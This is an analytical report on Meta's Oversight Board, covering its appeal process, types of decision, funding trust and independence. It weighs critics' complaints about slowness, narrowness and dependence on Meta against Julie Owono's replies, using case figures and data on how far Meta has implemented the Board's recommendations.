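# Criticisms of Meta's Oversight Board and Julie Owono's Replies

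## What the Oversight Board does and Julie Owono's part in it

The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It deals with content moderation, which means making rules about what users may post and enforcing them by removing, labelling, hiding or restoring posts. Meta, then called Facebook, created the Board in 2020 and funds it through an irrevocable trust, which means the company cannot take the money back. Board co-chair Paolo Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta's commitments now cover the Board's operations through 2028. The Board began taking cases in October 2020. It published its first five decisions in January 2021 and overturned Meta in four, according to its *How we do our work*.

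Julie Owono, a French and Cameroonian lawyer, has been a member of the Board from the start and has answered its critics in interviews since 2021. Before that, she spent years at a campaigning group, pressing the same companies these critics do.

### How an appeal works

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a user who thinks Facebook wrongly removed their post must first appeal to Meta. If Meta stands by its decision and the post is eligible for outside review, the company issues a reference number, and the user then has fifteen days to appeal to the Board. The user can submit a written statement explaining why they posted, why they think Meta was wrong and how the decision could affect other people. Since April 2021, people have also been able to appeal when Meta leaves up a post they reported. The Board cannot review private messages, Marketplace listings, WhatsApp content or decisions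 that Meta takes to meet a legal obligation.

Staff sort the appeals, and a case selection committee made up of a rotating group of Board members picks cases by majority vote, normally within ninety days of the appeal. Almost every appeal ends at this stage. Users had submitted more than two million by March 2023, Owono said in PolCommTech's *Meta Oversight Board with Julie Owono* (2023). The committee looks for cases that represent a recurring problem. One of her examples was whether a user may discuss the prison conditions of the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or what the Taliban are doing in Afghanistan, without Meta treating the post as praise for a dangerous organisation.

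A panel of five members then takes the case. At least one comes from the region the post mainly affects, and the Board keeps the panellists' names private for their safety. Meta has to hand over the post, its history and the reasoning behind the company's decision. The panel can ask for more, such as figures on how far the post spread, but Meta may decline if it judges that the information is not reasonably required, or if it has legal, privacy or technical objections. Every panellist must vote. The draft decision then goes to the whole Board, which can send the case to a new panel by majority vote.

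In 2023 Owono described a single ninety-day limit for this process. The 2025 bylaws allow up to ninety days to select a case and set a target of ninety more, counted from the public announcement, to decide it. A standard case can therefore take six months without missing a deadline.

The published decision contains a ruling on the post and usually some recommendations. The ruling is binding, so Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days unless doing so could violate the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a parallel context, but it acts on them only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity. The recommendations are advice about Meta's rules or systems. Meta must respond to them publicly within sixty days but may reject them.

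Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reported in September that the Board had ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and had made nine recommendations. Meta had to remove the deepfakes, but it only had to reply publicly to the recommendations.

The Oversight Board can also advise Meta when it rules in the company's favour. A 2026 case in the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* concerned news reporting about a Russian activist who tore up his passport at a press event. The Board upheld Meta's decision but concluded that the company should make an exception to its privacy rules.

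### Types of decision

The process above produces a standard decision. The Board has two shorter forms, and both also bind Meta on the post in question.

- A summary decision deals with a case in which Meta changes its mind after the Board has picked it out. The panel publishes a short analysis of the original mistake, without a vote of the full Board. In one 2026 example, a user had appealed against Meta's decision to leave up an Instagram comment mocking someone for using a wheelchair.
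- An expedited decision is for urgent situations with consequences offline, and the Board must finish it within thirty days. Meta can ask for one and the co-chairs decide whether to accept. The co-chairs can also put a case on this track themselves, but only with Meta's consent. The Board issued its first two in December 2023, both about the Israel-Hamas conflict.

The Board also writes policy advisory opinions, which are longer, non-binding reports on general policies rather than single posts. Meta requests them, and the Board may decline. In the first, published in February 2022, the Board urged tighter limits on sharing private home addresses. The best known, from December 2022, contained 32 proposals about cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for posts by high-profile users.

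The Board's remit expanded from Facebook and Instagram to include Threads in February 2024, and the Board has more recently begun to consider whole accounts as well as posts. In 2026 it decided a case about a permanent account ban. It also took up the case of an Instagram account that Meta had disabled, whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and whose name contained a racial slur (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2 December 2026). The 2025 bylaws still leave user appeals about profiles, pages and groups for the future.

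### From campaigner to Board member

Owono was born and raised in Cameroon, studied international law at the Sorbonne and practised at the Paris Bar. She is executive director of Internet Sans Frontières (Internet Without Borders), a non-profit in Paris that defends freedom of expression online.

She described how that work went in the Technology Policy Institute's *Julie Owono on the Importance of Establishing a Democratic Agenda* (2022). Cameroon's government had cut off the internet and then blocked social media, saying it wanted to fight fake news and hate speech. Her organisation concluded that officials did not understand why Facebook and Twitter left up posts that the officials thought plainly wrong. It told the companies to publish their rules and explain them to both users and the government. It also brought officials, telecoms companies, platforms, diplomats and local groups into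 the same discussions. By her account, the government dropped its plans to block access and had not returned to them by 2022. It is unclear from her account alone how much the talks influenced that decision, but the episode explains much of her later faith in getting companies to answer questions in public.

Owono said in 2023 that her organisation had made countless recommendations to platforms without necessarily getting any follow-up. In February 2020, as a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, she moderated a panel discussion about the planned Board. She joined the Board three months later, according to the Center's *BKC Community Members Named to Facebook’s Oversight Board* (2020). She later founded the Content Policy & Society Lab at Stanford University.

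As an activist, Owono had assumed that a company as rich as Meta could easily take down bad content, but serving on the board changed her view. "I have been extremely humbled ever since I joined the Oversight Board," she told the Technology Policy Institute.

Board members can serve up to three terms of three years each, nine years in all, as Carozza and San Martín explain in *Oversight Board Leadership Update*. Owono misstated this limit in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Five Years of the Oversight Board, from Experiment to Essential Institution*, a podcast episode of January 2026, when she said that she would be gone in five years because "it's a maximum of three years terms". The Oversight Board renewed 17 of its 2020 members for second terms from 1 April 2023. Owono still appeared in the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* in late April 2026, after a second term on that schedule would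 have ended, so she has probably begun a third, which could last until 2029. Her membership in December 2026 is likely but unconfirmed.

### Her general position

Owono gives a personal reason for joining the Board and a political one. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, she recalled being a student in France, an immigrant and a Black woman whose path seemed already laid out, and finding on social media a place to speak that led to other opportunities. She wanted other people to have the same chance, and a way to defend it when a platform removed what they wrote. In the Oversight Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, a 2026 written Q&A, she argues that platforms have become a kind of legal order that crosses borders. She had seen how their mistakes hurt users in countries that people in Silicon Valley rarely think about, and she says she "didn't want to simply critique that from the outside."

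This reflects a general view about power, which she set out most fully in 2023. She argued that any company, group or individual with some power needs checks and balances. Good intentions are not enough, in her view, because a person with the sole power to decide what is wise will end up abusing it. Until the Board existed, a handful of executives and unseen moderators made the final decisions about speech on Facebook. She sees the Board as complementing governments, civil society, researchers and the industry itself, and says it cannot solve the problem alone.

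Owono describes the Board's task as holding Meta to a method from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United Nations treaty that protects freedom of expression, not telling the company which opinions to tolerate. The panel asks whether the rule was clear enough for an ordinary user to follow, whether removing the post was necessary for a legitimate aim, such as protecting someone's life, and whether a milder measure would have been enough. The treaty binds states, not companies, but Meta has publicly committed to respecting human rights, and the Board judges it against that commitment.

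The argument from checks and balances is a good one for having some outside body, but how much this one checks Meta depends on what it can make the company do. Owono's wording on this varies. In the 2026 piece she wishes people knew "that our decisions are binding on Meta, and that Meta has complied", and rejects the idea that the company can simply set the Board aside. This is true of rulings on posts, but Meta may refuse the Board's recommendations, which are the part of its work that can change the rules for everyone else. She was more exact in 2023, when she distinguished rulings from recommendations and said that bodies like hers will have a lasting effect only if companies act on their proposals. By then the Board had set up an implementation committee of its members to track what Meta does with its decisions and recommendations. Owono values even a public reply from Meta, since her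 organisation often got none.

### Where she has answered

Her main statements about the Board come from these occasions:

- May 2021: an interview with the news agency AFP.
- October 2021: a podcast with fellow member John Samples for the non-profit outlet Tech Policy Press. Hendrix (2021), in *A Conversation with the Oversight Board's Julie Owono & John Samples*, introduces it as part of a series on the Facebook Papers, the documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen brought out of the company.
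- June 2022: the podcast of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.
- March 2023: *Wonks and War Rooms*, the PolCommTech podcast, with Elizabeth Dubois of the University of Ottawa.
- November 2023: Harvard's podcast *Cold Call*.
- June 2025: a lecture at the Oxford Martin School. The University of Oxford's *Ensuring AI Accountability* (2025) is an abstract for the event and not a record of what she said there.
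- January 2026: the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode, with Carozza.
- 2026: the Board's written question-and-answer piece.

Of the two most recent sources, the Board sponsored the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode and published the question-and-answer piece. The episode's host, Ben Whitelaw, thanked the Board on air for its financial support, but he also raised the complaint that it costs a lot for the number of cases it hears. The written piece contains no hostile questions. The interviews of 2022 and 2023 are better evidence of how Owono argues when someone else is asking the questions, and she concedes more in them.

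Critics say the Board takes too long and hears too few cases to help more than a tiny fraction of the people affected by Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. They also say it cannot be independent of Meta, which created it, pays for it and controls much of the information it sees. Their third criticism is that it argues over single posts while Meta's software selects what billions of people see and makes most of the removals.

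## Is the Board too slow and too narrow?

The Board usually rules on a post weeks or months after people have seen and shared it. The ruling binds Meta only on that post and, at most, identical copies, while users publish billions of items a day on its platforms. In a December 2025 report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a Brussels campaign group, said oversight would only be effective if it were "a lot bigger and a lot faster" and could change how Meta's platforms work. Penfrat also argued that moderation on those platforms had got worse since the Board began.

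In 2022, David Wong and Luciano Floridi published an assessment of the Board's strengths and weaknesses that also suggested improvements. PolCommTech recommended the assessment to listeners alongside Owono's 2023 interview.

Staff cuts have added to the worry. Recruiting News Network's *Meta's oversight body prepares to lay off workers* (2024), which carried the Washington Post's reporting, said that the Board had told some employees their jobs were at risk, and warned that a smaller staff could weaken its ability to police the network. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) confirmed "targeted budget cuts" that year. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, staff expected another round of layoffs in 2026. The first cuts did not obviously reduce the number of cases. The Board issued 65 decisions in 2024, and Owono was still citing about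 60 a year in January 2026.

### Appeals, cases and deadlines

Owono's own figures support the critics' point well. In June 2022 she told the Technology Policy Institute, from memory, that users had sent in 1.5 million appeals by October 2021 and that the Board had published 23 decisions. If the two figures cover the same period, the Board published about one decision for every 65,000 appeals. By March 2023 users had sent in more than two million appeals. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech in January 2026 she paraphrased the criticism as "you only work on 60 ish cases per year", compared with millions or billions of posts.

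In 2024, the latest year with a full count, the Board received 558,235 appeals, including eight cases that Meta referred. It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, but 31 of them were summary decisions, in which Meta had already reversed its original decision. Standard and expedited decisions alone come to about one for every 16,400 appeals. The odds are better than in 2022, partly because users now send far fewer appeals.

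Not every appeal is serious. Owono said the 1.5 million appeals included messages amounting to "I don't like your CEO". When the host asked whether a machine sorted them, she said she could not answer accurately. But the people who reach the Board are a small fraction of those who object to Meta's decisions. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's five-year report of December 2025, cites a Meta figure of more than seven million appeals in February 2024 alone from people whose posts the company had removed under its hateful conduct rules.

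Outside review on a larger scale is possible. Appeals Centre Europe, a body that settles disputes between platforms and users in the European Union, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. More than half were eligible, and where the Centre could examine the post, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, though. It also handles individual disputes and does not have the Board's role of advising Meta on its rules, so it is a fairer comparison for users who want a post restored than for those who want a rule changed.

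There is less evidence on speed. Owono said in 2023 that the Board had occasionally run slightly past its ninety-day limit in very contentious cases. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) records that the Board selected its first case about a disabled account on 20 January 2026 and ruled on 4 June, 135 days later, against a current target of ninety. The posts dated from December 2024 to July 2025, so even the newest was more than ten months old when the Board ruled. This was a new kind of case, and it cannot show how long the Board takes on average.

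Owono said in March 2023 that the Board had never used its expedited route, but it did so that December. One of the first two cases concerned a Facebook video of a kidnapping during the Hamas attack of 7 October. Meta had removed the video, but restored it behind a warning screen after the Board took up the case. The Board then overturned the original removal and supported restoring the video with the screen. The thirty-day limit runs from the day the Board accepts a case, so the ruling still came about two months after the attack. In 2024 the Board issued two more expedited decisions, on the violence that followed Venezuela's election. Those decisions were quick by the Board's standards, but two out of 65 is not many for what it called the biggest election year in modern history.

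The Board can respond sooner by issuing a statement instead of a ruling. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement from its co-chairs about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Donald Trump. Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics complained of suppression. Such a statement puts public pressure on Meta but does not oblige it to do anything.

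### Owono's reply

When the host of the PolCommTech podcast described the Board as a pause for reflection after the event, Owono agreed that its decisions generally come "after the fact". But she disputes the idea that the Board should keep up with the flow of posts.

Owono told the Technology Policy Institute that "the board is not a content moderator." Moderators will always have to judge individual posts, and in her view they often lack clear guidance from above. Speaking for herself, not the Board, she said it was exhausting to react to one post or scandal after another, since with billions of posts "we would react a billion times a day". A faster and larger appeals body would still leave moderators with the same unclear rules.

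The Board should therefore choose cases for what they can change. Owono said in 2023 that a good case affects many users besides the one who appealed, and that settling it should prevent similar cases. Her fellow member Carozza made the same argument on Ctrl-Alt-Speech, saying that the Board was never meant to resolve disputes on an industrial scale, so the number of cases is the wrong way to judge whether it is worth its cost.

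Each ruling has to affect more than the post it decides, and Owono sees this as partly the implementation committee's job. She gave the example of one of the Board's earliest cases, in which Meta had removed a post that used a quotation attributed to a Nazi leader to criticise the Trump administration. The Board told Meta to restore it. Owono said other people might use the same quotation to criticise the Indian authorities' response to COVID, so the committee was asking Meta how it treated similar quotations elsewhere and whether it was applying the decision to them.

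The example is well chosen, because readers can't tell from the words alone whether someone is praising a Nazi or accusing a politician of behaving like one. But Owono described the committee's questions, not Meta's answers, and didn't say how many posts Meta had restored or left up as a result. The committee was also asking for more than Meta is obliged to give. Meta's duty covers only identical posts, so a different post about a different government may well fall outside it.

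Her reply therefore depends mostly on the recommendations, which Meta can refuse, and on her own condition that companies "actually act on them".

### How much Meta has carried out

In the same interview, she said that Meta had responded to 128 of the Board's 180 recommendations, or 71%, and called this "a really good ratio". The ratio counts replies, which can include refusals. According to Meta's own summary, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company has promised to answer every recommendation and had answered 326 by the end of 2025.

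The figure that the Board now uses is about implementation. Its five-year report states that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report a few months earlier had been more careful, giving 74% as the share that Meta had implemented, had in progress or described as work it already did. It also published the breakdown, as of August 2025:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
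|---|---|---|
| Carried out in full, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Carried out in part, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

The rows add up to 315, not the Board's total of 317, and the first four come to 77%, not 74%. These discrepancies are small. The word "implemented" is a larger problem, because the Board had published proof of full implementation for about a fifth of its recommendations, and of full or partial implementation for about a third. Carozza's wording on the podcast was closer to the table. He said that about three quarters were implemented "either in whole or in the process of being implemented".

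The Board's record is improving. The two rows with published proof had grown by 32 recommendations since the previous annual report. Some of the 89 in progress will presumably move into those rows, although the Board notes that work in this category can take a long time.

The Board's data team does this counting and asks Meta for proof. Meta keeps a separate tally with looser labels. In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta marked 21 entries as "complete", but some fall short of the Board's test. One concerned researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a tool for following what spreads on social media, and now needed access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library. The Board would count the recommendation as implemented when Meta supplied a full list of the former users and showed that it had admitted at least 75% of them within three weeks. Meta declined to share the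 list, citing privacy. It described its new application portal and closed the item. It closed another without reporting the survey the Board had requested on whether researchers could still do their work with the new tool.

Where Meta has acted, the effects can be far larger than expected from the number of cases. In its first policy advisory opinion, in February 2022, the Board urged the company to find alternatives to penalising users. Meta took three years to introduce one. Since early 2025, people who break one of the less serious rules for the first time can avoid a strike on their account by completing a short educational exercise. In three months nearly three million people started it and more than 80% finished, so well over two million avoided a penalty. This is the best evidence for Owono's view that case numbers are a poor measure.

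Meta was also slow to start explaining its removals. Owono recalled on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that Facebook used to take down a post "and that was the end of the story". In several early cases, including the Nazi quotation case it decided in January 2021, the Board asked Meta to tell users which rule they had broken. Meta has done so since 2024. It also tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request and, unless the law forbids it, which authority asked. Turner reports that notification rates for removals after formal government reports rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over one year.

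It is harder to show that a change in the rules led to more speech. The Board's best-known attempt concerns "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan from the Iranian protests of 2022. It literally means "death to Khamenei", Iran's Supreme Leader at the time, but the Board held that protesters used it to mean "down with Khamenei" and that Meta should not treat it as a threat. Meta agreed to allow it in the context of the protests. The Board reports that Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29%, measured across the same pages, groups and accounts.

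Holding the set of accounts constant is sensible because new accounts joining the protests then cannot explain the rise. But the Board gives no dates and no number of posts, so the increase could be from 100 to 129 or from 100,000 to 129,000. It also gives no comparison group, such as posts with another protest slogan that Meta had always allowed. Use of a slogan rises and falls with events in the street, so without a comparison, the increase could be due to the new rule protecting political speech in Iran, a busier month of protest, or both.

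The Board published more detail about a similar measurement. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to stop automatically removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", about people Meta had designated as dangerous. Its data team then compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts that had each drawn more than 50,000 views. It found 19.5% more such posts per day in the later period. Because the Board gave the dates, readers can see that the later period began in the month Israel killed the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar, whose death would have increased use of the word under any rule.

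### A wider remit

The Board has also tried to address the criticism that it is too narrow by taking on more kinds of decisions. Owono said on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the pressure to do so came from several sources. Members soon saw sensible options besides leaving a post up or taking it down, and agreed with Meta that they could also order a warning screen. Meta suggested adding Threads almost as soon as that platform opened, and the Board issued its first Threads decision, about comments on Japan's prime minister, in 2024.

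Disabled accounts matter more to many users, since losing one can mean losing friends, customers and years of photographs. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is its first ruling on the subject. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the account posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban and the removal of those images and three other posts.

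The Board was much less satisfied with how Meta had reached this decision. Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Over the previous year, the company had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped its owner from broadcasting live. Instagram had no penalty between that and a permanent ban. Meta also contradicted itself in its public explanations, stating on one page that a thirty-day restriction could follow five strikes and on another that it took ten.

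Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board offered general principles for the industry rather than formal recommendations. Meta has no duty to respond to these principles. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation material they had never posted, or had never told them why it disabled their account. Board members have received complaints like these since 2020 but cannot take them up as appeals. Meta chose the first account case and referred it to the Board, and users who lose an account still have no right to bring a case themselves.

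## Can a board paid for by Meta be independent of it?

Critics argue that Meta gains a reputation for accountability from the Board while giving up very little power. They point out that the company designed the Board, appointed its first members, pays for it, supplies much of the information it uses and decides which disabled accounts it may consider.

### The case against

In May 2020, the month Facebook named the Board's first members, the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan published the essay *Facebook and the Folly of Self-Regulation* in Wired. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) lists it among many early dismissals of the project. Other writers called the Board "toothless" or saw a "Potemkin quality" in it, meaning an impressive front with nothing behind it.

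A fuller version of the argument appeared in The Daily Beast in May 2021, on the day the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. *Facebook’s Toothless, Authoritarian ‘Oversight Board’ Is Downright Trumpy* compared the members to consultants whom a company pays to review a tiny slice of its decisions, but who cannot examine the financial motives behind those decisions or order the company to change its business model. It concluded that the Board was "first and foremost a public relations stunt".

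Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, agrees that the Board exists "at the whim of its creator". No law makes Meta obey its rulings, so they have force only while Meta keeps its promise to follow them. But Douek concludes that the Board has achieved "meaningful independence" from Meta. The Board has gone beyond the narrow task Meta gave it and obtained reforms that activists had sought for years without success.

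Douek criticizes what the Board does with that independence. Journalists report its rulings much as they report a court's, legal databases carry them, and Israel's Supreme Court has cited the Board as an example of the due process Meta offers its users. The Board gained this acceptance while avoiding some of the hardest questions it faced. In the Trump case, it upheld the suspension but left Facebook to decide how long it should last. It applies human rights law without explaining what idea of free speech guides it, and it tracks whether Meta carries out its recommendations more closely than whether users are better off.

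Douek argues that outsiders reward a body like the Board for following proper procedure, so it has little reason to risk a controversial answer. Meta set up the Board because people increasingly saw its moderation as illegitimate, and the company benefits from the Board's good name whether or not it influences any ruling. One part of this criticism has weakened since 2024 because the Board has published some figures on users, including the nearly three million who began an exercise to avoid a penalty.

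### What the trust protects

Meta pays for the Board through the irrevocable trust. The money can only be used to fund, manage and oversee the Board's operations, according to Engadget's *Meta commits another $150 million to its Oversight Board*.

Six trustees, chaired by the lawyer Stephen Neal, look after the fund. They include a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* explains that the trust owns a company that employs the Board's director and staff. The staff who help prepare a ruling against Meta therefore do not work for Meta. By August 2025 the Board's co-chairs had also become managers of that company, which gives them a direct part in setting the budget.

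Other rules protect the members. Meta cannot dismiss them, and its current and former employees cannot join, according to Meta's *oversight board facts*. Employees' spouses are also excluded. Meta appointed the original group, but the Board now recruits its own members. Carozza told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that he was one of the first to join this way, about two years after the Board began.

These safeguards protect cases already under way. If the Board orders Meta to restore a post that embarrasses the company, Meta cannot sack the panel or take back its funding.

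### What Meta has paid

Meta has announced four contributions:

| Announced | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | The Board's launch and first years |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million | Extends funding through 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Extends funding through 2028 |

Press reports of the 2024 commitment differ. In April 2025, Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reported at least $35 million a year for three years. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cited Reuters for a minimum of $30 million a year. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) describes a single "contribution of $30 million", and the table uses that figure. A budget of $30 million to $35 million a year would total $90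 million to $105 million over three years. If the reports of an annual budget and a single contribution are both right, most of that money must have come from earlier payments still in the trust.

Meta's support has since become less certain. Earlier in 2026, Platformer reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Meta had also told members that it might stop paying after 2028. The two sides were negotiating a compromise. One option was to break with Meta and have the trust create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

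In April, Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* added that Meta had paid only half of a reduced amount for 2028. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had committed to funding the Board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed".

Carozza then announced the May payment without giving the amount, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* and other outlets reported it as $13 million. That is less than half of even the lower annual figure attributed to Reuters. If the Board gets no other new money for 2028, it will have to draw on savings or shrink.

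### What Meta still controls

The trust cannot make Meta pay again. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, calls the Board "perpetual in theory but time limited in practice" for this reason. It also compares the Board with international human rights courts, which rely on the support of the states that created them. The comparison is a fair defence of the Board, since a court can depend on governments and still rule against them. But Meta is the Board's only funder, while those courts usually answer to many states, and no single state can close them by withholding its money.

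Meta also decides which cases and policy questions it refers to the Board. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, and the Board called the withdrawal "disappointing", according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). Platformer's sources said in 2026 that referrals had slowed in recent months. Meta promised in May to keep sending difficult cases.

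The Board would still have posts to judge if Meta referred few cases, because almost all the appeals it receives come from users. But users cannot appeal the disabling of an account or request a policy advisory opinion, so the Board needs Meta's cooperation for the work that extends furthest beyond individual posts.

The Board also depends on Meta for information, and the company can refuse some of its requests. Carozza said on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the Board sees a great deal of confidential material under formal guarantees and negotiates over what it may reveal. Members therefore have access that most outside researchers lack, but Meta has a say in how much of the evidence the public sees.

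Finally, the Board cannot work for anyone else unless Meta agrees to change the Board's legal documents. Engadget reported that some AI companies had privately shown interest and that the Board had raised the idea with Meta in autumn 2025. By April 2026, Meta had not indicated whether it would agree.

Meta has some reason to hesitate, because Board members have spent years receiving private briefings on its systems and might now advise its competitors. But Meta readily changed the documents before, when the trust wanted to fund a new organisation to settle moderation disputes in Europe. Weeks before Engadget's report, Turner wrote on Meta's behalf that the Board was becoming "an industry-wide resource". Meta can prevent the Board from reducing its dependence on the company by taking on a second customer.

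The Board can still do some work outside Meta's platforms without the company's involvement. In July 2026 it published research on whether leading AI models restrict free expression. The models it tested included one of Meta's Llama models, and Meta had "no role in this research", according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

### Owono's reply

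Owono does not accept that Meta's money affects what members decide. She told PolCommTech in 2023 that the Board's separate structure keeps it apart from "all the commercial and PR interests". She said that whether a decision would be bad for Meta's business "is not something we think about". Speaking for herself, she added that every social media platform needs a separate body of this kind.

In the Oversight Board's 2026 question-and-answer piece, Owono answered the harshest charge, that the Board is "simply a PR exercise". She wrote that this "fundamentally misreads how the institution actually functions." As evidence, she said that Meta must carry out the Board's rulings, has done so, and must reply publicly to its recommendations. She added that the Board is not perfect and that its mandate has limits.

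This is a good answer to the claim that Meta decides the cases. The Board overturned the company in four of its first five decisions, and Douek, who criticises the Board at length, also finds it independent. It is a weaker answer to the claim about publicity. A company that wanted the Board mainly for its image would have good reason to obey a few dozen rulings a year on individual posts, since most require very little of it.

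Owono's answer also doesn't settle whether the Board's funding will be renewed. Members could ignore Meta's interests in every case and still need its money after 2028. This could make them more cautious even if nobody at Meta asked them to be, although Douek attributes the Board's caution to the rewards for seeming uncontroversial rather than to fear for its budget. There is some evidence against this worry from 2026, when the Board publicly criticised Meta's deepfake rules in September and the company's handling of elections in October, while the Board's funding beyond 2028 was still uncertain.

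### Carozza's answer on cost

When the host of Ctrl-Alt-Speech asked in January 2026 whether the Board was too expensive, Carozza, not Owono, answered. He agreed that it was expensive for a human rights institution, but said it cost "less than one 100th of a percent" of Meta's annual turnover.

Meta reported revenue of about $164.5 billion for 2024. A hundredth of a percent of that is about $16.5 million. Using the two annual figures attributed to Reuters, the Board's share was:

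- $30 million ÷ $164.5 billion = 0.018%
- $35 million ÷ $164.5 billion = 0.021%

Both are about twice what Carozza claimed. Meta's revenue would have to exceed $300 billion for $30 million to be less than a hundredth of a percent of it. His figure is right if he meant only the $30 million Meta contributed in 2024, spread over three years, which is $10 million a year, or 0.006%. It could also be right for 2026 if Meta's cuts brought the budget below that threshold, but the size of those cuts is not public.

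His broader point still holds after the correction, since even the higher figure is only about two cents for every $100 Meta takes in. The cost looks much larger when measured against the Board's output. Engadget reported that the Board had received more than $280 million and published more than 200 decisions, or roughly $1.4 million per decision. This overstates the cost of a ruling, because the money also pays for recommendations and the trust may not have spent all of it. Carozza points instead to changes such as Meta's crisis protocol and the translation of its rules, which he says let hundreds of millions of users read them in their own languages.

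The Board costs Meta a small share of its revenue, so the company could fund it for decades without much effect on its finances. The Board's survival therefore depends mainly on whether Meta still wants it.

### Cross-check

The dispute over cross-check, Meta's system of special treatment for high-profile users, shows how the Board learns about and investigates something embarrassing to Meta. The Board learned of the system in 2021 while considering Trump's suspension, according to *Oversight board slams Meta for special treatment of high-profile users*, an AFP report published by eNCA. But the system's problems became prominent only after Frances Haugen leaked internal documents, according to Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022). The Wall Street Journal broke the story. The Board then spent about a year investigating and published its opinion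 in December 2022.

Meta had told the Board that cross-check served its human rights commitments, but the Board found in its opinion that the program "appears more directly structured to satisfy business concerns". Meta chose many of the protected users for their commercial value. When a protected user's post seemed to break the rules, it could stay up for days or months awaiting further review, including the period when it was spreading fastest. Meta had not established whether the extra review led to more accurate decisions.

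Among other changes, the Board wanted Meta to remove or hide the most serious posts while reviewers reviewed them again. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, defended cross-check as protection against mistakes such as taking down journalists' reports from war zones. He said Meta had already widened access to the system and added controls on who could join it.

On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Owono described this history as one of the Board's most important achievements. She said it had "exposed" a separate process for high-profile users and "revealed that this pipeline had backlogs". The host then credited the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story. The public already knew about the special treatment from the leak, so Owono is wrong that the Board exposed its existence. Her claim is reasonable for the details, since the Board examined how the system worked and published its findings.

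The Board was therefore willing to accuse its funder of putting business first, though it was much less able to find the problem on its own. Before the leak, the Board knew that cross-check existed, but it took a whistleblower and a newspaper to show the public what was wrong with the program.

### The January 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Users could now call gay people mentally ill or describe women as property. Meta also stopped searching automatically for less serious violations. It had sometimes asked the Board for advice on major policy changes, but Engadget reported that it did not consult the Board on these.

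Mark Zuckerberg justified creating the Board by saying that his company should not decide so many questions of speech and safety alone. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* reported that critics were now asking what the Board was for. In Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025), Ben Wyskida of the Real Facebook Oversight Board, an independent group of critics, said the Oversight Board's members should "resign en masse" because Meta had sidelined them.

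The Board instead responded through its cases. In April 2025, in its first rulings since the overhaul, it complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had published nothing about whether it had first examined the risks to human rights. The Board upheld some of Meta's decisions to leave posts up, including posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, and ordered the company to remove others containing racist slurs.

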